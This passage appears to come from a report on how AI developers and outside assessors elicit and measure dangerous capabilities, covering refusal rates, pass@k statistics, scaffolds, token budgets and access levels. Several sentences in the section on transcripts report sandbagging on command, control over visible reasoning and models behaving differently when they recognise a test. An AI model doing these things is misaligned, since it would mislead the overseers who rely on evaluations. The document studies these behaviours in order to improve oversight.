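Anthropic has published a refusal rate for at least one ordinary coding test. Digital Applied (2026), citing the company's June card, reports that 20.9% of Claude Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a safety refusal partway through and continued with an older model. The card also gives the effort setting (maximum) and the number of trials (five). *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that safeguards lowered Fable 5.1's score on the same test by 5.1 points, although the tasks involved no hacking. A reader would want these figures for every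 test of dangerous capabilities.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's November card on an exercise in which teams of specialists used Mythos 5.2 for biological research. Anthropic disclosed that the teams had significant operational problems, which it linked to particular products and tools and not necessarily to the model's ability. The exercise may therefore understate what the model can do when those products and tools work properly. Mowshowitz also asks what result would have crossed the threshold.

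Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives the argument behind some of these judgements. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, but lists as a limitation that these abilities might be stronger than it believes. It redacted the public version, so a reader should check its explanation of the redactions before treating a gap as an oversight.

OpenAI's general statements are less useful. Its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) introduces the capability results by saying that OpenAI tried various elicitation methods, including scaffolds and prompts "where relevant". Readers have to check the individual tests to find out which methods OpenAI used for each. Some results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, are easier to interpret. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI measured the model's highest hacking scores without the public product's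 safeguards. On a reverse-engineering test, OpenAI published scores for one attempt (88.0%) and for four (99.2%), so outsiders can compare their own result with the score for the same number of attempts.

A system card can also change after release. The change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has six entries for September alone. In one, 19 days after publication, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a medical test that it had configured wrongly. Outsiders could hardly have found that error from the scores. Anyone who may later need to show what a developer disclosed at release should save a dated copy.

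For Google, the STREAM comparison and the Future of Life Institute's table both cover Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose report dates from June 2025, so neither shows how Google documents the models it released in late 2026.

### Signs of a weak test

Signs of poor elicitation often appear in the report, and more appear in the transcripts, the full records of what the model did. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) lists missing tools, models that give up too early and answers in the wrong format, all of which real users can fix. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, so a tester has to check the cause.

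When a model gives up early, its run ends well below the token limit, often with a message that the task is impossible. The tester can rerun those tasks with an instruction to keep going. If the model then solves some of them, the first score was too low. Runs that end at the limit suggest the limit was too small, and the tester should raise it to see whether the score rises.

Formatting failures are easy to find for anyone with the transcripts. A model may write "about forty" where the marking program expects a number, and score zero for a correct answer. A tester can read a sample of the zeros and count the correct answers. If 10 of 50 sampled zeros are correct, a reported score of 30% should be about 44%.

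To check for missing tools, the tester lists what an ordinary user of the product would have and reruns the test with those tools. A developer may have a good reason to withhold one. Stein-Perlman points out that OpenAI's Deep Research had no internet access when it scored 70% on a set of professional-level hacking puzzles. Solutions to old puzzles are often online, so blocking the internet prevents cheating. But it also means the score only measures how well the model hacks when it can't look anything up.

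If the scoring counts refusals as failures, a reader can use the refusal rate to work out how much refusals could have lowered the score. Suppose a model refuses 20% of the tasks and solves 60% of the rest. Its reported score would be 48%, but it might have been able to solve anywhere from none to all of the tasks it refused, so its score without refusals would be between 48% and 68%. A tester with a helpful-only model can rerun the refused tasks to see how many it solves.

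A score that doesn't change from one model generation to the next is also suspicious, because newer models are usually better. OpenAI reported 59% for both o1 and its successor o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. When SecureBio, which developed the test, later asked them to find every correct answer, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement. Reed and colleagues note that SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not ignored it. In such cases, the tester should try a harder format and see whether the newer model scores higher.

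Transcripts are less reliable evidence if a model can hide what it is doing. Astra was able to underperform on tests without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but the company ranks the model among the best it has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise that they are being tested. In an audit of Mythos 5.2's behaviour, Anthropic reported that this recognition seemed to affect a real choice in 43% of the transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. The audit examined conduct rather than dangerous abilities, but readers of capability test results would need the same estimate.

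### The charge that companies hide weak tests

In June 2025 Stein-Perlman argued more broadly that companies elicit their models' capabilities poorly, so they underestimate them, and that they publish too little for outsiders to tell by how much. OpenAI and Anthropic, for instance, gave models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although Anthropic had earlier planned to allow ten. On some tests, outside testers had also got far better results from the same models than Meta and Anthropic had.

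Stein-Perlman also found a change that a reader of a single report would miss. With Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said that one set of biology tests could no longer rule out danger because it was too easy. With Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on that set and didn't mention its earlier view. Comparing two successive reports takes an hour or two and is probably the easiest check available to an outsider.

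Stein-Perlman admits to picking the examples and says that public information doesn't allow a systematic analysis. The examples show that some tests were weak, but not how common weak tests are or whether any company withheld details to conceal one. The charge about disclosure has better support, since Reed and colleagues found no full account of elicitation in three of the most detailed reports of that spring.

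A company can reply that details of its elicitation would help attackers or give away trade secrets, and Reed and colleagues think either concern may explain the omissions. These are good reasons to withhold a prompt that gets round refusals, a set of virology problems for fine-tuning, or the company's best scaffold, which may have cost a lot to build. They don't justify leaving out the number of attempts, the token limit, the refusal rate or the hours that staff spent, because attackers and competitors would learn very little from those.

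Reed and colleagues suggest that the company handle sensitive details by showing everything to an independent third party, which can then state publicly whether the elicitation followed best practice. In their scoring, a company that withheld details for stated security reasons still got credit if a third party had vouched for those details.

### When the record is silent

Suppose a developer has promised to test hacking ability with a model that almost never refuses. The developer's system card reports a low score and doesn't mention refusals. An outsider then gets a much higher score. The developer may have used the promised model without saying so, or it may have used the ordinary one. Someone judging the developer can say it's in doubt whether the developer kept its promise, and can ask which model it used, but can't yet say that it broke the promise.

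An omission is more suspicious when the company usually reports the item. Anthropic disclosed that it used helpful-only versions in its weapons tests for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a later model card listed every other method for those tests but not that one, readers would have good reason to ask why. The Future of Life Institute found no elicitation methods in xAI's disclosures for Grok 4, so the absence of any particular method means very little in that case.

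An outsider's result can sometimes reveal how the developer tested when the developer didn't report it. If switching on one ordinary tool raises the score from the reported 20% to 60%, with the same model, tasks and scoring, the developer almost certainly tested without that tool or with a broken version of it, because a working one would have produced a score close to 60%. The inference is much weaker if the outsider also changed the prompts, allowed more attempts and fine-tuned the model, because any of these could have produced the gain.

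If a developer has a duty to report, as large developers do under SB 53, leaving a required step out of its report can also be a breach. The developer might violate that duty even if it tested well and kept its promise about elicitation.

### The access that would settle it

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access for outside assessors. At the lowest, AL1, assessors can send the model prompts and read its outputs, and they get minimal information about it. AL1 access can include a helpful-only version of the model with the safety filters off. AL2 adds limited access to the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and substantial information about the model. AL3 gives full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model, and comprehensive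 information. Charnock and colleagues believe these levels match what the European Code calls best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes.

Some outside assessors get more than 20 working days with a model, while others get no access before release. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an assessor finds nothing in a few days, that only weakly supports the developer's claim that there was nothing to find.

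In a dispute over a promise, the developer's records usually matter more than deep access to the model. An assessor who can fine-tune a model may prove that it is far more capable than the developer reported and still not know which scaffold the developer used, but could quickly find that out from the run logs. The assessor should also get the prompts, the settings, the staff's notes on failed runs, the exact model snapshot, and enough time to rerun a sample of the tests.

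If a developer promised to use particular methods, an assessor can check that from the developer's testing records. OpenAI, for example, promised to test with its highest settings and best available scaffolds. If the developer promised to match realistic attackers, as Anthropic did until February 2026, the assessor also has to find out what such attackers could get from the model. That requires a helpful-only version of the model and, if the attackers could fine-tune it, permission to fine-tune it too.

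Companies worry that this kind of access could leak secrets and take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think ordinary precautions from other industries can probably deal with both problems. Assessors can sign confidentiality agreements, use temporary accounts and read sensitive documents on the company's premises, and the company can appoint one person to handle their requests. The assessor's independence also needs checking. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports, and how the testers were chosen and paid was the least reported point, averaging 0.15 out of 2.

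Most outsiders have only the public product, whose safeguards can hide abilities and whose usage limits can make a large test impossible. But according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply to use Mythos. That would help them show what the model can do, but it wouldn't give them Anthropic's test logs. Private critics will often be able to establish only a well-founded doubt about the developer's testing, which they would then have to take to someone who can demand the records, such as the European Commission or a court.

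## Making the two results comparable

Suppose a developer reports that its model solved 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an outsider reports that the same model solved 80%. The gap may have little to do with how hard either team worked. The teams may have used different tasks, marked the answers differently or allowed different numbers of tries. Luck also matters when a test has only a few dozen tasks. A judge should first check that both teams tested the same version of the model through the same product, and then work out how much of the gap each remaining difference explains.

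### Differences that have little to do with effort

Two teams can report results on the same benchmark but run different tasks. METR's RE-Bench has seven machine-learning research tasks. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) covers only five, because the other two need internet access, which Google blocks for security reasons. Anthropic ran modified versions of four of the tasks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and warned that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's because of differences in infrastructure. A fair comparison uses only the tasks that both teams ran in the same form.

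The same runs can produce very different numbers under different scoring rules. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to write a program that removes near-duplicate entries from a file. Across 30 runs, the model's median accuracy score was 70.2%, compared with about 67% for a program that returns the file unchanged. Anthropic counted a run as a success only if it reached 80%, and 4 of the 30 runs (13%) did.

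Extra tries are easy to miss when the scaffold makes them internally. Google describes its Gemini scores as single-attempt unless marked otherwise. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the model produced several solutions within Google's scaffold and then rated them itself.

A person may also supply the hard step for the model. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes OpenAI as saying that its models could not solve realistic simulated network attacks "without being explicitly given solver code". If an outsider gave a model such code and reported a success, the result would reflect the code as much as the model's ability.

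That leaves chance, and the three things most people mean by better elicitation: a larger inference budget, a better scaffold and further training.

### Changing one thing at a time

An ablation separates these causes by starting from the developer's set-up and changing one thing at a time until it matches the outsider's. The judge first tries to reproduce the developer's score. If that fails, an unreported setting still differs and will distort every later comparison.

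Differences in tasks, scoring and number of attempts are easy to correct for. A judge with both teams' logs can drop the tasks that only one team ran, mark all the answers by one rule, and count only first tries. Correcting for differences in inference budget, scaffold or training requires new runs. So does correcting for human help, because someone has to repeat the task without the hints.

*Frontier Lag* shows how hard it is to make two results comparable using only published scores. It breaks a drop in SWE-bench Verified score from 80.8% to 9.9% into nine downgrades, including less reasoning, a weaker scaffold and fewer tools. Only three of the nine are based on measurements from that benchmark, and each of those three also switches to an older model, so the measurements don't separate the effect of the setting from the effect of the model. The paper offers the breakdown only as an illustration.

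Even perfectly matched runs don't show a fixed share of the gap for each cause. A scaffold that keeps notes adds little if the run stops after ten minutes, and extra hours add little if the model has no record of what it has tried. Together they may add a lot, and whichever change the judge makes last will seem to produce the combined gain. A judge could average over every possible order, but the number of set-ups to test doubles with each additional change, so seven changes need 128.

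Deciding blame takes much less work. The judge can sort the changes into two groups: those that the developer promised or could easily have made, and those that it couldn't reasonably have made. Rerunning the developer's test with the first group added shows what a proper test would have found. The rest of the gain, including any effect of combining the two groups, depends on methods that the developer had no duty to use.

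### The mathematics of repeated attempts

A model that succeeds in 10% of its attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries (1 − 0.9^10, from the pass@k formula 1 − (1 − p)^k). One team can therefore report 10% and another 65% even if the model behaves identically in both tests.

The formula needs the true success rate, but testers have only an estimate. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, warn that putting the observed rate into the formula gives a biased answer. Suppose the true rate is 10% and many teams each make 20 attempts. A team that sees no successes calculates a pass@10 of 0%, and a team that sees four calculates 89%. The teams' average is about 57%, below the true figure of 65%. The bias arises because pass@k rises steeply at low success rates and then flattens, so unlucky teams underestimate it by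 more than lucky teams overestimate it.

Chen and colleagues use an estimator without this bias. The testers make n attempts at a task, where n is at least k, and count c successes. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only failures. With 20 attempts and 2 successes, there are 184,756 possible groups of ten, of which 43,758 contain no success, so the estimate is 76%. A single team's estimate can still be too high or too low, but over many teams the estimates average out at the true figure. For a whole benchmark, the testers calculate pass@k for each task and then take the average.

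A benchmark's average success rate with one attempt per task isn't enough to work out the result with more attempts, because that depends on the success rate for each task. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) compares two invented sets of three tasks. A model solves the tasks in one set 0.1%, 70% and 90% of the time, and those in the other 5%, 10% and 25% of the time. With one attempt per task, it averages 53% on the first set and 13% on the second. With twenty attempts, it solves an average of 67% of the first set and 84% of the second at least once, because it will probably fail all twenty attempts at the 0.1% task.

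The attempts also have to be independent. If the outsider lets the model read its earlier failures before it tries again, the gain comes partly from the scaffold, and the pass@k formula no longer applies.

Recalculating a score from a developer's old runs may still be slightly unfair to the developer. A setting called temperature controls how varied a model's answers are, and varied answers help when only one of many attempts has to be right. For one model, Chen and colleagues got the best single-attempt results at a temperature of 0.2 and the best results over a hundred attempts at 0.8. A developer that had planned for many attempts would have chosen different settings and probably got a higher score.

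### How Google and Anthropic changed their counting

*AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* gives Google's first RE-Bench score for Gemini 2.5 Pro as about 0.15 and the later score as about 0.72, where 0 is the basic solution that comes with the task and 1 is a good human solution. In its card of May 9, 2025, Google puts the later score at 0.73 and explains that it recalculated the score using METR's methodology. The model was the same, but the first score reflected a single attempt, while METR's method takes the best result from many runs within a fixed total time.

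The same card still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of expert performance on average and calls it "still far from matching human performance". Both scores can be right, since a model whose typical run is poor may still produce one excellent run in forty. But Google updated the score without changing its argument, based on the typical run, that the model probably couldn't speed up AI research much. A research team that can start forty runs overnight and keep the best would care more about the 0.73.

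Anthropic moved in the opposite direction. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes an earlier plan under which Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Anthropic reasoned that someone could probably improve a model that passes 10% of the time until it passed far more often. By the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card, Anthropic was judging its AI research tests by the average result of a single attempt.

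The company made at least as many attempts as the outsiders. It made 20 attempts at a set of 42 hard software tasks, and the model solved an average of 9.65 tasks (23%) per attempt, below the threshold of 50%. On the task of removing near-duplicates, the model succeeded in 4 of 30 runs (13%), below the threshold of 20%.

The old rule could have given very different results. Ten of those 30 runs drawn at random would include a success 82% of the time, so the model would probably have passed the near-duplicates task. For the 42 software tasks, we can only work out a range from the published average. If the model solved the same tasks every time, its score after ten tries would still be about 23%. If it had an equal chance on every task, its score would rise to about 93%. An outsider would need the results for each task to know where in that range the model falls.

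Anthropic had some reason to change the ten-try rule. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% fails all ten tries 35% of the time, so the rule could easily miss it, and thirty runs measure the rate much better. But Anthropic could have kept the thirty runs and still treated a 10% success rate as a warning. The same system card does count any success in 5 to 30 attempts for hacking tasks, so an outsider has to check the counting rule for each test.

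### When extra attempts reflect real use

Allowing a model several attempts is realistic when the user can easily recognise a success and failures have only minor consequences. Chen and colleagues measured how much the ability to check answers matters. One of their programming models solved 37.7% of 164 problems with a single answer per problem. It solved 77.5% when it gave 100 answers per problem and automatic tests picked out a correct one. Choosing the answer to which the model had assigned the highest average probability, instead of using the tests, solved only 44.5%, so most of the gain from 100 answers depended on the tests.

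Hacking is often like the case with tests, because an attacker can see whether an exploit opened the system. But someone with ten protocols for growing a virus may need weeks in a laboratory to find out which one works, and may lack the skill to tell why the others failed. The single-attempt score better estimates how much the model would help that person.

Even a checkable task may allow only one try. A well-monitored company might lock an intruder out after the first failure, though an attacker with a copy of the company's software can still practise on it repeatedly. Google made a similar distinction within RE-Bench, using the best runs on tasks where the model can see its score and the average on one task where it can't, because there the model couldn't choose its best run.

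Ten attempts also use about ten times as much compute as one. If the outsider gave the model ten one-hour attempts at each task, the fair comparison is with a developer that spent ten hours per task in whatever way worked best.

### A worked example

In the earlier invented example, the developer reported a score of 20% and the outsider reported 80%. The developer gave the model one try at each of 40 hacking tasks, and it solved 8. The outsider dropped ten tasks whose software wouldn't run, allowed five tries at each of the other 30, and used a longer time limit and a better scaffold. The outsider reported that the model solved 24 tasks, with no extra training or human help. A judge with both sets of logs can remove three of these differences without running any new tests.

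| Comparison | Developer | Outsider | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 8 of 40 (20%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 60 |
| Only the 30 shared tasks | 8 of 30 (27%) | 24 of 30 (80%) | 53 |
| No credit for partial solutions | 8 of 30 (27%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 43 |
| First tries only | 8 of 30 (27%) | 14 of 30 (47%) | 20 |

Two-thirds of the gap is gone, and chance could explain the rest. Of the 30 tasks, both set-ups solved 5 on the first try, only the outsider's solved 9, only the developer's solved 3, and neither solved 13. The difference is (9 − 3)/30, or 20 points, with a standard error of √(9 + 3 − (9 − 3)²/30)/30, or about 11 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −1 to 41 points, which includes zero.

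To settle this, the judge runs every task ten times in each of four set-ups. The model averages 28% with the developer's set-up, 32% with the longer time limit alone, 36% with the better scaffold alone, and 48% with both. The full difference is still 20 points, but the margin of error is now at most 8 points on these 30 tasks. The judge would need more tasks, rather than more runs, to estimate how the model would do on other hacking tasks.

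If the judge adds the time limit first, the time limit accounts for 4 points and the scaffold for 16. If the judge adds the scaffold first, the scaffold accounts for 8 points and the time limit for 12. A 4-point step is too small to distinguish from chance, even with 300 runs in each set-up. Suppose the developer had promised to use the best available scaffold, and this scaffold came with the developer's own product, but the developer had promised nothing about time limits that long. The judge should then add the scaffold first and attribute about 8 of the original 60 points to the broken promise.

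Allowing five attempts instead of one added another 23 points. An attacker can easily tell whether an attempt at these tasks has worked and would try again if it hadn't, so the developer's single-attempt score was a poor measure of the danger. Still, the developer broke a promise only if it had said it would test with several attempts.

### Published successes are a selected sample

Outsiders who try to beat a developer's score and fail have little to publish. Suppose fifty teams each run those 30 tasks once with set-ups no better than the developer's, so each team's expected score is 27%. The best of the fifty will score about 45% on average, by luck alone. If only that team publishes, readers see a gap of about 18 points even though there is no real difference.

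The same thing happens when a single team tries fifty prompts on the same tasks and reports the best one. Anyone judging the developer should ask how many teams and set-ups were tried before the published result, and should rerun the winning set-up on fresh tasks. If the improvement was luck, most of it will disappear in the rerun.

If fifty teams try to get a model to break into a well-defended system and only the one that succeeds reports its result, the model can still do it, and there may be enough attackers for one of them to find the method too. But the success is only weak evidence that the developer was careless, because the other 49 teams also missed the method. If only three teams had tried and all three had succeeded, the evidence would be much stronger.

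### Outsiders can also test too weakly

Academic researchers often publish low scores that are weak evidence of what the best models can do. *Frontier Lag*, which first appeared in May 2026, examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. It compared each paper's strongest model with the best model available at the time of the test, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. The median paper's strongest model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is about 8 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on that scale.

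Most papers didn't report test dates, so that figure relies on estimated dates. Among the 746 papers that reported a date and covered a model with a known score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Many papers also left out settings that strongly affect a score. Among papers with full text available, only 21% of those on models that can reason step by step reported whether reasoning was on, and about 6% of those on models that can use tools reported whether the model had any. Yet about half of all the abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general.

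*Frontier Lag* did not rerun any tests, so it can't show how many of the papers' conclusions would change with a stronger model or better elicitation. It also found no significant evidence that papers with negative conclusions tested models further behind the best models than papers with positive conclusions did. The audit is a good reason to distrust a general claim that AI can't do something, but not to assume that any particular paper is wrong.

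A developer accused of weak testing may cite an academic paper that reports a similarly low score as independent confirmation. If the researchers used an older model, one attempt per task and no tools, their result does very little to support the developer's rule-out claim. The judge should compare the paper's test conditions with the developer's as carefully as they would for an outsider's high score.

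## Scaffolds, tools and computing budget

Changing only the scaffold can affect a model's score enormously or not at all. METR swapped scaffolds around the same models on software tasks and found no clear difference. When ARC Prize changed the harness on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's score at its low reasoning setting rose from 17.5% to 98.0%. Anyone judging whether a developer should have tried an addition to the model needs to know what it does and where it helps.

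### How a scaffold raises a score

A language model on its own reads and writes text. The simplest kind of scaffold, called ReAct, puts the model in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing again. More elaborate scaffolds add to this loop.

Tools help with work that a model does badly, such as multiplying long numbers, where it can mostly avoid mistakes by running code. But the scaffold has to suit the model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) mentions preliminary results in which Claude Opus 4.5 did better with plain ReAct, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, a more complicated scaffold. A developer that tests every model in the same in-house scaffold may therefore underestimate what some of them can do.

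Memory saves the model from solving the same problem repeatedly. OpenAI found that the two memory settings that tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the puzzle games also cut its output tokens by five-sixths.

A scaffold can also divide the work among several copies of the model. In Triframe, one copy suggests a strategy before each action, several others propose actions, and another group rates the proposals. The software carries out only the highest-rated action, so the raters can screen out a bad proposal before it does any damage.

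*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold for games with unknown rules that gives a clear example of checking and retrying. The model writes its understanding of the game as a small program that predicts the result of each move. The scaffold replays every past move through the program and lists the wrong predictions, and the model uses the list to correct the program. The model then uses the program to search for a route to the goal without making any real moves. When the model plays that route in the game, the scaffold compares each result with the prediction and stops at the first mismatch, so that the model can revise the program and try again.

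In one game, the player has to carry a symbol to a goal and refuel at stations that work only once. Without the stop at its first wrong prediction, the model assumed it could reuse the stations. It played on for 42 moves after that prediction, went back to an empty station and ran out of energy.

Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the scaffold at a time and ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten ARC-AGI-3 games that take people the most moves.

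| Version of the scaffold | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Notes in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for a route | 59.2% |
| No check on each move during play | 52.4% |

These scores depend on efficiency as well as success. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline by the model's number of moves and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many moves as a person gets 25%. Part of the loss in each row may come from levels that the model completed, but in more moves than the baseline. Someone testing for danger would care less about wasted moves, unless each move risked detection.

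The check during play matters most here, and it takes almost no extra work because the game immediately shows whether a prediction was right. A scaffold can help much less on a task without that feedback.

### What a larger budget buys

Suppose a model has to repair a program that fails its tests. With a small budget, it reads part of the code, guesses at the fault and runs out of tokens. With ten times as many tokens, it can read the rest of the code, reproduce the fault, try a repair, and try another if the tests still fail. A long run produces more text than the model can take in at once, so a bigger budget may help very little unless the scaffold summarises the earlier steps.

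A tester could instead use the same tokens to start the task afresh several times. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) compared the two uses at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models on five benchmarks in one simple scaffold. Each model attempted every task ten times, and in half of those attempts it received automatic feedback on whether each answer it submitted was right.

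Splitting one long run into ten short ones raised the share of problems solved at least once from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, but only from 67% to 70% on SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of real software repairs. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, three of the newer models did worse with ten short runs, presumably because a short run ends before the model makes enough progress. Newer models generally gained less from the split, so a developer that only adds attempts may still miss what a recent model can do in one long run.

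### Measurements from 2023 and 2024

Gains in percentage points are hard to compare across benchmarks. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts the gain from an addition, such as a scaffold or tool, into training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the addition, and C′ is the estimated compute needed to train a model that reaches the same score without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

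One of their examples is Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on questions of fact, mathematics and dates, although GPT-3's training took about 20 times as much computing, so the gain on those questions is more than 20. A selection of their estimates shows how little computing some additions need.

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per use |
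|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one language benchmark, less on others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| An agent that searches and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times |
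| A trained checker that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times |

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single figure. Many of the figures are lower bounds, and each applies to particular benchmarks. More training helps with nearly everything, but a tool such as a calculator helps with sums and not with essays. Still, the gains are large. Under Anthropic's policy until February 2026, a fourfold increase in effective compute was reason enough to repeat the full set of tests, and each addition in the table was equivalent to a larger increase than that on at least one benchmark.

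In METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI's own later training of the model raised agents' success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, according to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR measures post-training enhancements on GPT-4*. METR's better prompts and tools produced a smaller gain, which could be due to chance. If that held generally, an outsider would struggle to get much more from a model that a competent developer had already trained to work as an agent.

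In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (2024), Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested simple agents on InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 hacking puzzles at high-school level. Before the test, Palisade fixed minor faults in the benchmark's software and left out some tasks that no agent could have solved, as Google DeepMind had done. A developer can hardly argue that adding a plain agent is unreasonable. But repairing a test also raises scores, so a judge should rerun the developer's agent on the repaired version before attributing the whole gain to the outsider's agent.

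### Token budgets in 2026

McFadyen and colleagues raised the token limit far above what published evaluations usually allow, and measured the average gain across their six models.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised to | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
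| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 15.5 points when the software told the model whether its answers were right and 8.3 points when it didn't. Even the lower figure makes the model look a little better than it is, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any submitted answer was correct. A user without the answer key would have to pick out the right one.

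The table shows little gain from larger budgets on software tasks because the usual limits there were already high. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro by about 25%. Published Terminal-Bench results come from limits equivalent to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens. A developer that stopped at the bottom of that range missed far more performance than one that stopped at the top, which missed almost none. On HealthBench, by contrast, a limit 600 times higher barely improved performance. The model gets no useful feedback there on whether its advice is good.

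Success on hacking tasks depends strongly on the token budget. AISI found in March 2026 that success on its tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. About 8% of AISI's short hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model finished a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million.

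AISI also estimates how long a hacking task, measured by the time a human would need, a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, that estimate rose from about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours at 50 million. Newer models gain more from a large budget than older ones. A developer that keeps last year's token limit for consistency will therefore underestimate each new model by more than the one before.

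Raising the token budget eventually stops improving results. METR gave Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in one of its scaffolds, 32 million instead of 8 million, and the result barely changed. A judge therefore can't assume that the developer's limit was too low just because an outsider's was higher. The useful evidence is whether the developer's own curve of score against budget was still rising when the runs stopped.

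### The same model in different scaffolds

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. With the standard harness it scored 70.3%, as Mowshowitz reported that month. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had scored 99.9% with the adapted harness and 62.7% with the standard one in September. The newer model therefore gained about 8 points over its predecessor in the standard harness, and switching to the adapted harness added about 30 more.

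The higher score also cost less. In September, GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $26,098 in the standard harness and $18,817 in the adapted one. With reasoning turned off, the model still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, far above its best score in the standard one, so extra reasoning did not make up for the missing memory. A developer that tested for danger in the standard harness could not use its budget as a defense.

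Commercial coding agents also leave room for improvement. Zeng and colleagues compared their scaffold with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI, on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. Their scaffold scored 34 to 41 points higher across four model configurations. Claude Fable 5, for example, scored 58.7% with the commercial agent and 99.2% with their scaffold.

Anyone can study the public games while building a scaffold, so some of that gain may be specific to those games. The scaffold also helped on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra won 19 of 21 public games with the scaffold and 11 without it. At maximum effort, it won 21 with the scaffold and 19 without it, which suggests that a larger computing budget can sometimes replace a better scaffold.

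Many readers had asked METR whether its simple scaffolds were underestimating models on its software tasks. METR ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, both commercial coding products, and compared their time horizons (the length of task that a model completes half the time) with those from its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. It then resampled the results many times to see how often the commercial product came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what you would expect if the two performed equally well. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%.

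One likely reason is that the products are designed to work with a user present. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was there to reply. METR also found a fault in its own scoring, which had rejected some correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks. METR fixed the fault before comparing the results, but a less careful team could have wrongly attributed the lower scores to the scaffold.

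Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, help to explain why scaffolds matter so much in some cases and so little in others. They let a model rewrite its own scaffold after seeing its failures, and compared this with giving it more attempts. On Terminal-Bench, three models averaged 67.6% in a scaffold whose only tool was a command line. Taking the best of five attempts without rewriting the scaffold, chosen by the benchmark's own tests, raised the average to 82.0%. The best rewritten scaffold reached only 69.7% per attempt.

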